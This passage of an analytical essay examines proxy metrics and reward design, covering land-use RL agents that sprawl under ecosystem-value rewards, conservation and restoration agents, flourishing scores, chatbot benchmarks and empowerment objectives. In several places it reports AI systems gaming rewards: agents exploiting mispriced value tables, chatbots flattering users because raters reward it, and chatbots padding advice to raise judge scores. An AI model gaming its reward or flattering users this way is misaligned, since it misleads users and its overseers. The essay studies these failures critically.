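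The meadow errors become a regressional problem if a council favours the plans with the largest recorded gains, because it will tend to pick plans whose surveys happened to overstate the gains. Neutral grassland is an extremal case because one new meadow among wheat fields adds variety, while a hundred identical meadows add much less per hectare. In *Doing Business*, simple rules and thriving companies may both result from a capable government, in which case copying the rules would not make companies thrive. The bank's altered data are an example of the adversarial variant.

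Forest carbon is the least certain match. An owner who deliberately exaggerates the threat to a forest fits the adversarial variant. But if many owners make honest forecasts, those who happen to guess too high will receive the most credits, which fits the regressional variant. West and colleagues' results are not enough to tell which occurred. The missing hedges fit none of the four variants, because the developers were rewarded for a prediction and nobody went back to measure the proxy.

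### Developers and optimisers

The evidence about which habitats earn units applies fairly directly to AI. A landowner sows neutral grassland because it pays, and a program rewarded in units would choose it too. The program would only need a way to try all 131 outcomes and compare their scores, not a motive of its own. Agents trained on a table of land values have exploited the table through this kind of search, and chatbots can learn to flatter users because raters reward flattery.

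The comparison is weaker where people gain something outside the score. Developers want cheaper houses, and the World Bank wanted capital. A program trained only to increase units has no such interest, unless its training has given it other goals. It also lacks human restraints. An ecologist who could save a client thousands of pounds by marking down a meadow may refuse out of honesty or fear of losing their career. If an assessor's mistakes raise a program's reward, training will reinforce whatever behaviour leads to those mistakes, even if the program has no concept of deceiving anyone.

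Landowners also respond to a metric more slowly than AI programs do. A landowner has to buy seed and wait about five years for a meadow, which gives the government time to notice a problem and revise the metric. A program working in a simulation can test thousands of plans in an hour, so it is likely to find a flaw in the reward long before a yearly review would. But an AI developer who notices the flaw in time can correct the reward and retrain the program from scratch, whereas England's landowners have already signed agreements to keep their meadows for 30 years.

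## Training agents on ecological value scores

Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained a reinforcement learning agent to redraw a land-use map of Lake Malawi's western shore and used the yearly value of ecosystem services directly as a reward. When this value was the only reward, the agent aggressively expanded the built-up area.

### A price for every hectare

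The map covers 25 by 25 kilometres. Water takes up 45.2 per cent of it, crops 24.5 per cent, rangeland 19.7 per cent, buildings 7.9 per cent, wetlands 2.4 per cent and trees 0.3 per cent. The agent works on one patch of 5 by 5 kilometres at a time, divided into 100 cells of 25 hectares. At each step it picks a cell and converts up to five hectares from one land type to another, for at most 500 steps. It cannot change water or wetland.

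The prices come from benefit transfer. *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) supplied the relative values, which are averages of studies from around the world. Yao scaled them so that a hectare of water is worth $554 a year, a figure from a study of a wetland elsewhere in southern Malawi.

| Land type | Global average, per hectare a year | Ratio to lakes and rivers | Price in the Malawi study |
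|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | $25,681 | 2.05 | $1,136 |
| Lakes and rivers | $12,512 | 1.00 | $554 |
| Built area | $6,661 | 0.53 | $295 |
| Crops | $5,567 | 0.44 | $246 |
| Trees (tropical forest) | $5,382 | 0.43 | $238 |
| Rangeland | $4,166 | 0.33 | $184 |

The local figure of $554 does not affect what the agent learns, because the study divides every price by the highest one before training. Doubling the figure would double all the prices and leave the reward unchanged, so the agent learned from global averages.

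The value of a patch is *V* = Σ *s*ᵢₖ*e*ₖ, where *s*ᵢₖ is the share of cell *i* under land type *k* and *e*ₖ is the rescaled price of that type. The reward for each step is the change in *V*. Turning five hectares of trees into buildings changes a fifth of a cell, so the reward is 0.2 × (0.26 − 0.21) = 0.01.

Turning 1,000 hectares of forest into buildings would raise the recorded value from $238,000 to $295,000 a year, a gain of 24 per cent. The site has fewer than 200 hectares of trees but 12,300 hectares of rangeland, so most of the available gain would come from the rangeland. Building on all of it would add about $1.4 million a year.

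At fixed prices, the best plan is to convert every available hectare to the land type with the highest price. The agent moved toward that plan, and Yao describes the result as ecologically unrealistic urban sprawl. A rule already banned new crops or buildings in cells next to water, but it protected only the shoreline.

### What the urban price measures

The 1997 global estimate gave urban land no value because almost nobody had studied ecosystem services in cities. Costanza and colleagues added the figure of $6,661 in 2014, based on several newer studies. The figure covers ecosystem services, so it should reflect features such as parks and street trees rather than buildings. Yet the agent earned the full urban value for every hectare it built on, even if the new district had no trees.

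The difference between the two prices is also small compared with their uncertainty. The global average for urban land is $1,279 higher than for tropical forest, while the standard deviations for the forest's services add up to $6,526. A planner who saw both the difference and the standard deviations could reasonably treat city and forest as roughly equal, or conclude that the data don't show which is worth more. The agent had only the averages, so it treated the difference as a reason to build.

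Using such values in planning is not unusual, and Costanza and colleagues list regional land-use planning among the uses of valuation. But they call a single value per hectare a crude first approximation, and say that some uses need models that account for place and change over time. They do not suggest maximising these per-hectare averages.

### Repairing the reward

To prevent the sprawl, Yao kept the shoreline rule and added five terms to the value:

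- three bonuses for grouping trees, crops and buildings into continuous blocks, with weights of 1, 4 and 2
- a penalty for crops and buildings next to water, with a weight that rises from 1 to 6 during training
- a bonus for trees next to water, with a weight of 5.

With these terms and the original prices, new buildings appeared in clusters, trees increased along the shore and no single conversion dominated.

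The main version of the study also raises the price of crops by 35 per cent, to $332, to represent regenerative farming. Crops then have a higher price than buildings, and the main conversion was from rangeland and bare ground to crops. Any increase above 20 per cent would have given crops the highest price, but a 15 per cent increase would have left buildings first. The reward applies the higher price to every hectare of crops, however farmers manage it.

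The added terms did not correct the value assigned to buildings. Each grouping bonus is a weight multiplied by the natural logarithm of a sum that grows when neighbouring cells have the same land type. For a 100-cell patch of one type, the sum is 361, so the bonus is about 5.9 times the weight. The next table shows the score calculation for such a patch far from water.

| Whole patch under | Value at the listed prices | Grouping bonus | Total |
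|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 21 | 6 | 27 |
| Buildings | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Crops, at the higher price | 29 | 24 | 53 |

Before the repair, a patch of buildings scored 5 points more than a patch of trees, and it now scores 11 more. The logarithm makes it worthwhile to include a first small block of trees in a patch of crops, but away from the shore a large forest is further behind buildings than before. Near water, the new terms strongly favour trees.

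The repaired reward therefore depends heavily on the designer's judgement. Some of that judgement is well supported, since ecologists have long known that trees on a bank filter runoff from fields. The weights of 4 for crops and 1 for trees are a policy choice, and Yao says planners can tune them to suit their priorities. But Yao still calls the combined score, bonuses included, "total ESV" (ecosystem service value). A planning official who read that the agent had raised ecosystem service value might think that valuation studies supported the plan, when much of the score came from the weights.

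Another safeguard had no effect. It ends a training episode early if evapotranspiration, the water that land and plants release into the air, falls by more than a set percentage, but the study set that limit at 100 per cent, which a fall cannot exceed.

### A weak optimiser was enough

The agent was worse at raising its reward than a greedy search, which tries every permitted action, takes the one that adds most to the score and repeats. In Yao's comparison on 24 test maps, the greedy search did better on every map, raising the score by 12.95 on average, compared with 8.5 for the agent.

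This comparison used the repaired reward, so it does not measure the agent that produced the sprawl. But a reward based on value alone is even easier to maximize, because anyone with the price list could find the best plan by picking the highest price, without any training. The prices caused the failure, and a more capable agent would have covered the remaining land sooner.

Unlike the greedy search, the agent also had no water or wetland data in its input, so it could not directly detect which existing crops and buildings were beside water and added to the penalty. Yao suggests this is one reason the agent left some of them in place while the greedy search cleared them all. Adding a penalty to a reward does little good if the agent lacks the information to reduce it.

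The study covers one site, and its 24 test maps are shifted copies of at most eight patches. The run on value alone used different training settings from the others, and the study describes how the resulting maps differ but doesn't count hectares. In the simulation, the agent can also replace houses with trees instantly and at no cost. These limits make the plans poor guides for Malawi, but they matter less for the sprawl, because the price list alone is enough to predict it.

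### Sea otters and abalone

A reward can include the right things and still combine them badly. Sea otters eat northern abalone, a shellfish, and both species are endangered. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) trained agents to manage both species over ten simulated years. The agents could introduce otters, reduce otter numbers, act against abalone poachers, split their effort between those last two actions, or do nothing.

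Standard agents maximised the sum of the two species' densities, which the researchers had converted to a common scale. Other agents maximised a fairness-weighted score, an average that gives the lower density twice the weight of the higher one. Suppose one policy leads to densities of 10 and 2, and another to 6 and 5. The first has the higher sum, 12 against 11, but the second has the higher fairness-weighted score, (2 × 5 + 6) ÷ 3 = 5.3 against (2 × 2 + 10) ÷ 3 = 4.7.

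With all three training algorithms, standard agents reached a higher total than fairness-weighted agents but left the two species much more unequal. The fairness-weighted agents kept the scarcer species at a higher density.

This weighting protects the scarcer species less than a floor would, because a gain of more than two points for the more common species can make up for a loss of one point for the scarcer one. Iadine Chadès and colleagues, who built the ecological model in 2012, had used a stricter reward equal to the lower of the two scores, so gains for the more common species added nothing.

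A developer may not need to retrain an agent to make it fairer. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) started with agents already trained to maximise the total. They trained a second, smaller network to estimate how each action would affect the fairness-weighted score, and used it to make the fairer actions more likely. This network receives a running total for each species, because introducing otters may be fair when otters are scarce but unfair when abalone are scarce. The adjusted agents achieved the highest minimum populations while keeping their totals competitive.

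The same methods did much worse in a simulation with four crops. An agent trained on the total harvest scored 700, with almost nothing from its least-harvested crop. Training the same algorithm on the fairness-weighted score lowered the total to 483 but raised the least-harvested crop's contribution to 52. Two other algorithms trained on that score left the least-harvested crop at 0.05 or lower, and none of the adjusted agents got it above 0.22. Most of the agents failed to learn fairness even though it was written into their objective.

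Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues (2025), in *BoreaRL*, found a similar problem in a simulated northern forest, where trees store carbon but can also warm the frozen ground beneath them. Agents rewarded for carbon learned quickly and planted densely, reaching about 1,280 stems per hectare. Agents rewarded only for keeping the ground frozen barely improved during training. If a developer weights two such goals equally, the agent may improve mainly on the easier one, so the weights alone are a poor predictor of its behavior.

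Fairness weighting also requires a separate term for each beneficiary. Lake Malawi has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish that live nowhere else, but no term in the Malawi reward counts fish, so reweighting the existing terms could not protect these species.

### Choosing the target in CAPTAIN

In 2022, Daniele Silvestro and colleagues introduced CAPTAIN, software that trains an agent to choose which land to protect or restore. The agent's reward can count species directly. In their simulations, agents rewarded for the total area they protected lost more species than agents rewarded for preventing extinctions. Area is an attractive target because governments can measure it easily and have promised to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. But land can be officially protected without being well managed, as Xu, Rolf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reflections from the Workshop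 on AI-Assisted Decision Making for Conservation*.

The newest version plans restoration. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) reward the agent for a weighted sum of carbon, biodiversity and low cost. They trained five agents, all with a weight of 0.5 on cost, and shifted the other 0.5 in stages from carbon to biodiversity across the five. Each agent restored about 30 per cent of the land in 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species each.

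Even a low to moderate weight on biodiversity greatly improved the prospects of threatened species, while the forests captured only slightly less carbon. This is probably because many sites store similar amounts of carbon but contain different species, so a small weight can decide between them. The result is encouraging for anyone adding a neglected good to a reward, but it depends on the two goals conflicting as little as they did here. The simulations also remove all disturbance from a site as soon as the agent restores it, which real projects cannot do. As a proof of concept, the researchers have applied the method to data on trees in South America's Atlantic Forest.

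The biodiversity reward measures what share of each species' population lives on restored land, and a critically endangered species counts 64 times as much as one of least concern. The share is a flawed indicator because it can rise when a species declines. If a tree species has 100 individuals on restored land and 300 elsewhere, its share is 25 per cent. If 200 of the trees elsewhere die, the share rises to 50 per cent. CAPTAIN's agent can only restore land, so it can't increase its reward this way, but an agent that also decided where to allow logging could.

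Silvestro and colleagues also explore funding restoration by selling biodiversity credits. In their simulations, a project earns one credit for each species that moves from a threatened category to a non-threatened one. It therefore earns a credit when a species improves from vulnerable to near threatened, but not when one improves from critically endangered to endangered. Like the poverty cutoff in the Multidimensional Poverty Index, this rewards helping those closest to crossing the threshold. A landowner paid in these credits would have reason to neglect the species closest to extinction, even though the agent's reward gives them the most weight.

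## Scoring AI systems by human flourishing

The agents that planned land use in Malawi and restoration in CAPTAIN earned rewards based on hectares, carbon and species. Ruan and colleagues propose a score for AI systems that affect people's lives, called Return on Flourishing, which measures how much those lives improve relative to the resources used.

The score covers six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. For each one, the researchers combine surveys with records that companies and governments already keep. Surveys can show whether people feel lonely or find meaning in their work, but they are too slow and costly for a company that is introducing AI quickly. Recorded figures such as household debt and divorce rates are available sooner but, like sickness absence, can rise for good reasons as well as bad ones.

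Three formulas turn these measurements into a target:

- Total flourishing, *F*, is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1.
- Return on Flourishing is Δ*F* ÷ *C*, the change in *F* divided by the resources spent.
- The combined objective for an AI system is *R* = αΠ + β*F*, where Π is profit, output or whatever the system pursues now, and α and β are weights.

### Trading friends for money

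Suppose a company scores each dimension from 0 to 10 and weights them equally. It introduces an AI system that lets staff earn more but leaves them working alone. Their financial wellbeing rises from 4 to 10, their relational wellbeing falls from 7 to 2, and nothing else changes. *F* rises by (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or about 0.17, so the project has a positive return even though staff relationships are much worse. Doubling the weight on relationships would make the return negative, but a 5-point gain in financial wellbeing would still outweigh a 2-point loss in relational wellbeing.

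The combined objective also lets profit make up for a fall in *F* itself. If α is 1 for each £1 million of profit and β is 10 for each point of *F*, a project that earns £3 million and lowers *F* by 0.2 raises *R* by 3 − 2 = 1. Ruan and colleagues expect β to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, but flourishing would dominate *R* only if α became much smaller than β.

Dividing by cost causes a different problem. A £1,000 leaflet that raises *F* by 0.001 has twice the return of a £10 million programme that raises it by 5, although the programme does 5,000 times as much good.

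Ruan and colleagues recognise that a sum permits harmful trades, and later in their paper they set five conditions for approving or expanding a project. The project must meet the minimum for each important dimension, protect affected groups, and improve on what would have happened without it. The result must also hold up under other reasonable weights and measures, and no feasible alternative may do better. In the example above, a minimum of 4 for relationships would stop the project.

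These conditions are not part of *R*, so a developer who copied only the formula would leave them out. A committee could apply them before approving a project, but a system trained to increase *R* would not be penalized for breaking them. Ruan and colleagues say in their abstract that they are not offering a "ready-made universal reward function", and they describe the score as an aid to decisions. Yet they also want flourishing "embedded directly into the objective functions" of technological systems.

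Nobody has yet tested the score in a workplace. Ruan and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary company that introduces AI into 2,000 jobs over a year, department by department, so that departments still waiting can serve as a comparison. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers report less autonomy, financial security and meaning. Under the safeguards, the company would have to redesign the jobs, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay.

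### What a chatbot says about a good life

Changes in people's lives take months or years to appear, so most tests of chatbots measure something that can be observed sooner. Some assess what a chatbot says about living well, and others assess how it treats a user. A chatbot might do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, for example if it gives excellent advice about making friends but then flatters the user into staying in the chat.

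*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests what chatbots say across seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, directed the work. The first six dimensions come from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who regarded religious community as one route to flourishing rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

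More than three-quarters of the benchmark's 1,229 questions have fixed answers. Many of these test knowledge, such as which hormone links obesity to endometrial cancer. The other questions ask for advice, such as whether to pay off debt or save. A judge model reads each piece of advice seven times, each time as an expert on a different dimension, and scores it if that dimension seems relevant. Advice about retirement savings that mentions talking to family can therefore also earn a score for relationships.

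Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of a model's scores on fixed-answer questions, advice on that dimension, and relevant advice on other dimensions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores. Among 28 models, OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, and the average was 60. None reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. The dimensions with the lowest averages were faith (35), meaning (56) and character (58).

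The models scored low on character because of the fixed-answer questions, on which they averaged 32, while their advice averaged 87. In each fixed-answer question, the model reads about two actions, such as phoning one's mother throughout a work shift and helping a friend escape from prison, and must say which of them are clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. Guessing among the four possible answers would give a score of about 25 per cent, but 11 of the 28 models did worse than that. This suggests a problem with the format or the marking more than a lack of moral knowledge.

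The low faith score also lowers the total considerably. Without that dimension, o3's overall score would rise from 72 to about 78.

### Changing the account of flourishing

In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) showed how much such scores depend on the account of flourishing behind them. They cut the benchmark to 807 questions, 57 per cent of which ask for free-text answers, and marked 20 models twice, once by general criteria and once by Christian ones. They kept the questions and the method of adding up scores the same, but changed the judge's roles and the definitions it applied.

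| Dimension | 2025 version, 28 models | 2026 general version, 20 models | 2026 Christian version, 20 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 35 | 79 | 48 |
| Meaning | 56 | 74 | 55 |
| Character | 58 | 66 | 56 |
| Happiness | 65 | 82 | 61 |
| Relationships | 67 | 84 | 73 |
| Health | 72 | 80 | 75 |
| Finances | 81 | 83 | 67 |
| Overall | 60 | 78 | 61 |

Every model scored 10 to 22 points lower under the Christian criteria than on the general version, and the ranking changed. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first on the general version with 85 but scored 63 on the Christian version, behind seven other models.

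In one example, someone deeply hurt by a close friend is struggling to forgive. The typical answer recommends journaling, therapy and time, and adds that forgiving often helps the person who forgives. It scores well on the general version and badly on the Christian one. An answer that quotes the Bible and suggests prayer and perhaps a pastor scores well on the Christian version, although the person had not mentioned religion.

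The 2025 and 2026 general versions also differ widely. Newer models explain some of the rise in the averages, but o3's own score rose from 72 to 84 after the revision. Anyone who compared the two scores without checking the questions would think o3 had become much better for people.

Skytland and colleagues argue that the general version isn't neutral either, because it favours what they call "procedural secularism", which treats purpose as something people choose for themselves and avoids religious claims. They ask readers to use the scores for comparison, not as verdicts on which model is right. They are right that the general criteria contain values, and publishing a second set makes those values easier to see. But they also note that the models can give Christian answers when asked. The 17-point drop therefore mostly reflects how the models answer when nobody has stated a faith, and many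 users would want that default.

### How a chatbot treats its user

MIT Media Lab's *Towards Open Benchmarks for Human Flourishing with AI* reports that 80 experts met in October 2025 to plan tests of how AI affects people. They listed 26 categories of risk, including lost skills and dependence, and 24 of opportunity, including stronger human connection. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 specific behaviours. For each behaviour, one AI model wrote three scenarios, and a second played a teenager or an adult and tried to make the chatbot fail in a conversation of up to six turns. A third model then judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

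Across 48,540 conversations, ten chatbots showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. Scores varied more between models for avoiding harm (30 to 68 per cent) than for doing good (59 to 75 per cent). The chatbots did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour in 16 per cent of tests. In one case, a student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis statement and outline, and the chatbot eventually did the student's thinking by writing the entire essay, though it later refused to invent citations.

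These percentages don't measure how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use, because the simulated users were trying to provoke failures. The judging is also uncertain. The judge model agreed with the majority of human experts in 83 per cent of reviewed cases. On four behaviours that several experts reviewed, pairs of experts agreed between 44 and 73 per cent of the time, depending on the behaviour. They agreed least about whether a chatbot was supporting a student's own learning. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what good treatment is, and a better judge model would not remove it.

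Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish separate results for each behaviour because the ranking depends on how they weight the 26 benchmarks. They also say that an AI system passing a test of support for independence does not show that its users become more independent. Only seven of the 809 behaviours concern environmental information, so ecosystems barely feature.

### What happens to users' lives

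Controlled trials can measure effects on users directly. The most informative one for flourishing scores concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of four groups for three weeks. One group talked to a sycophantic chatbot that agreed with users and supported their views, another to a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a third to one that questioned users' views. The fourth group had no assigned chatbot. All three chatbots used GPT-4o.

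People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations about personal decisions. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. After each conversation, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and rated the conversation more helpful.

The benefits did not carry over to the rest of their lives. Satisfaction with real-world social contact averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. The groups did not clearly differ in emotional wellbeing or in time spent with other people. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction may have been lower because people compared their friends with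 a chatbot that always understands and takes less effort.

A fifth of a point is a small effect, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Only one of the study's four main outcomes clearly differed between these groups. People with the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to seek advice from it relative to friends and family. Three weeks is also too short to show whether the effects grow or fade.

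In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. They did not rate its advice as more useful. A company that chose between these chatbots by users' preferences or their mood after a chat would pick the one that left people less satisfied with their social lives.

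Ruan and colleagues note that this trial mainly compares sycophantic with neutral chatbots, even though it included a group without a chatbot. It therefore gives little evidence on whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. An earlier month-long trial can't show this either, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Researchers assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of daily conversation, and only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

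Advice that sounds useful may not improve people's lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later said they had followed its advice. Yet the advice brought no lasting gain in wellbeing over casual conversation. The researchers followed up after two weeks, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, so the trial could have missed slower effects, such as those of a career change.

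What people say about advice can also differ from what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They preferred advice from an AI to advice from a person, but neither changed how much they gave.

Chatbots designed for a specific purpose have had mixed results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students with access to an app called Flourish improved slightly in loneliness, belonging and positive feelings compared with other students. The analysis included everyone with access, even those who rarely used the app; leaving them out could have exaggerated the benefit. The standardised effects on loneliness and belonging were only 0.03 and 0.04, which few people would notice. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a seven-week trial of a nutrition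 chatbot, completed by 81 people, in which the AI features had little or no effect on diet or emotional wellbeing.

### What training on these scores would reward

None of these groups reports training a chatbot on its score, so claims about how such training could fail are predictions. The benchmarks' marking schemes and the trials give these predictions some support.

In the 2025 Flourishing AI Benchmark, a judge answers 25 yes-or-no questions about each piece of advice, and each answer carries points. Three of the questions, worth 12 of about 30 available points, ask whether the advice refers to or agrees with the dimension's principles. Just mentioning a principle earns 3 points, as much as the judge gives in total for advice that would improve the user's health, relationships and sense of meaning. Training a chatbot on this score would therefore encourage it to add phrases such as "financial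 stability supports your sense of purpose", whether or not they help anyone.

The geometric mean discourages unbalanced advice but not this kind of padding, because similar phrases can raise the score on every dimension. Hilliard and colleagues plan to compare the judge with human experts and improve the questions. That would help, though a chatbot trained against the improved judge could still exploit its remaining weaknesses.

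Scores based on users' own answers can rise without their lives improving. The sycophantic chatbot did well on questions asked straight after a conversation, and answers to those are the easiest to collect at scale. A company can also raise its score by changing who answers. Suppose 80 workers rate their lives at 7 and 20 rate theirs at 4, giving an average of 6.4. If the company replaces the 20 with an AI system and surveys only those who remain, the average rises to 7 although nobody is better off. Ruan and colleagues' protection for affected groups would work here only if the company kept surveying the workers it replaced.

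They also warn that a loneliness score can stay level while someone spends less time with loved ones or has fewer people to call when ill, so they would measure these losses separately. This suits a yearly product evaluation, but a chatbot company would need users' permission to collect such private information, and the people most dependent on the chatbot might be the least likely to report a problem.

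Scoring can also push everyone towards one way of living. A chatbot trained on the Christian version would learn to recommend prayer to people who had not asked for it, and one trained on the general version would learn to favour therapy and self-reflection. The 2025 scheme gives a point when the chatbot strongly encourages or persuades the user to act in line with a dimension of flourishing. ImpactBench penalises similar behaviour, so a developer who trained on both tests would reward and penalise much the same thing. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user weighing a job offer demanded a definite answer. The chatbot replied "Turn down this offer", and the judge marked it down for choosing on the user's behalf.

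Archiwaranguprok and colleagues accept that people disagree about flourishing. They let outside experts and communities propose new behaviours, and they publish the transcripts so that critics can challenge a verdict. This makes the values easier to dispute, but it doesn't settle which one a chatbot should follow when two conflict. They also suggest that developers use failures on these tests to improve training, which would turn the measure into a target.

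The proponents' best argument is that AI systems already have targets, such as engagement and profit, and that these can be worse. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment supports this, since most people chose the chatbot that did them less good. The argument is a strong reason to measure what happens to users, but a weaker one to train on the present scores, because the benchmarks don't measure users' lives and nobody has yet validated Return on Flourishing. Ruan and colleagues themselves list first among their research priorities trials that compare using AI with abstaining from it.

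## Rewarding AI for widening people's options

Ruan and colleagues and the designers of the chatbot benchmarks had to decide in advance which outcomes make a life good. Sen's approach suggests that a developer could instead reward an AI system for what people are able to achieve and let them choose among the possibilities. The developer would then need a numerical measure of that freedom.

### Empowerment, a measure without goals

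In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a number of this kind, which they called empowerment. They defined it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the state of the world that follows. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information a sender can reliably get through a channel. Here the actions are the message and the resulting state is what arrives:

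empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*A* stands for the actions and *S*′ for the later state. *I* is mutual information, how much an observer learns about the actions by seeing the state. The maximum is taken over every way the agent could choose its actions, so empowerment measures potential influence, as Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) explains. When every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. A person facing eight unlocked doors to eight different rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If all eight doors led to the same room, she would have 0 bits.

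An assistant can increase someone's empowerment without knowing what they want. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to train a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the next lines became hard to predict, because the programmer probably had a decision to make there. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78 per cent of the time and deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. This is encouraging evidence for assistants that stop at decisions, but weaker evidence for the 2005 formula, because the training used predictability as a stand-in for it.

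Helping one person in this way can reduce another person's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with movable boxes. Assistants trained to maximise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. One stayed on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Assistants that tried to infer the user's goal harmed the bystander more often, in up to 96 per cent of layouts when they could freeze the bystander in place. Rewarding assistants for the sum of both people's empowerment protected the bystander better, but the user reached fewer goals.

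A more basic problem is that empowerment counts influence over things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove this with a small example in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. A person has four possible goals and three time steps. An assistant can either give her a board of seven switches that affect none of her goals, or unblock the actions that lead to the goals.

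With the board, she can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the other actions, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the board, and she can't reach any of her goals. Adding more useless switches can make the gap arbitrarily large.

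### Heitzig and Potham's objective

Jobst Heitzig, a researcher at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, put goals back into the measure. They introduced their objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and gave it a fuller set of axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). Their AI system, which they call the robot, needs a model of how the world changes, a list of goals each person might have, and a model of how that person would act if they had each goal. A goal is a set of states of the world. The robot doesn't guess what anyone currently wants.

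| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, *C* | 1 if the goal holds now; 0 if the process has ended without it; otherwise γ × the expected *C* at the next step | Discounted chance that a person reaches one goal |
| Individual power, *I* | log₂ Σ *C*^ζ, summed over goals | How many goals the person can reach, and how reliably |
| Present power, *P* | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*), summed over people | Everyone's power now, with most weight on the least powerful |
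| Long-term power, *L* | −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣ^*t* 2^(−η*P*))^ρ], summed over future steps *t* | Everyone's power over time, with penalties for unevenness and risk |
| Choice of action | Probability proportional to 2^(β*Q*), where *Q* = −log₂ E[2^(−*L*)] after the action | Better actions are more likely but not certain |

Capability is the probability that someone reaches a goal, discounted for delay. With γ = 0.99, a goal that someone would certainly reach in ten steps has a capability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

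If we ignore delay and set ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, someone who can reach any of four goals for certain has individual power of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Someone who has a 50 per cent chance of reaching whichever of eight goals they pursue has log₂ (8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit. With ζ = 1 both people would have 2 bits, so ζ sets how much reliability matters. Power can also be negative. Someone who can't influence which of four equally likely outcomes occurs has log₂ (4 × 0.25²) = −2 bits.

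Seven axioms lead to this formula. The first four force it to add up a contribution from each goal:

- Only the capabilities matter, whichever goals they belong to.
- Raising any capability raises power.
- A goal that is equally reachable in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

Under a fifth axiom, moving capability from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one increases power, so reliable goals count for more. Under a sixth, delaying every goal equally leaves rankings unchanged, so the contribution must be a power of *C*, with exponent ζ above 1. Under the last axiom, power over unrelated matters adds up, which requires the logarithm. For example, someone who can choose any of four meals and any of eight films has 32 combinations, and log₂ 32 = log₂ 4 + log₂ 8 = 2 + 3. The axioms for *C* leave more than one possible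 form, and Heitzig and Potham chose the discounted probability because it was the simplest that fitted them.

### Sharing power between people and over time

The formula for *P* favours equality. If two people can each reach four goals for certain, each has 2 bits and, with ξ = 1, *P* = −log₂ (¼ + ¼) = 1. If one can instead reach 16 goals and the other only one, they still have 4 bits between them, but *P* = −log₂ (1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. However many goals the first person could reach, *P* would never rise above 0.

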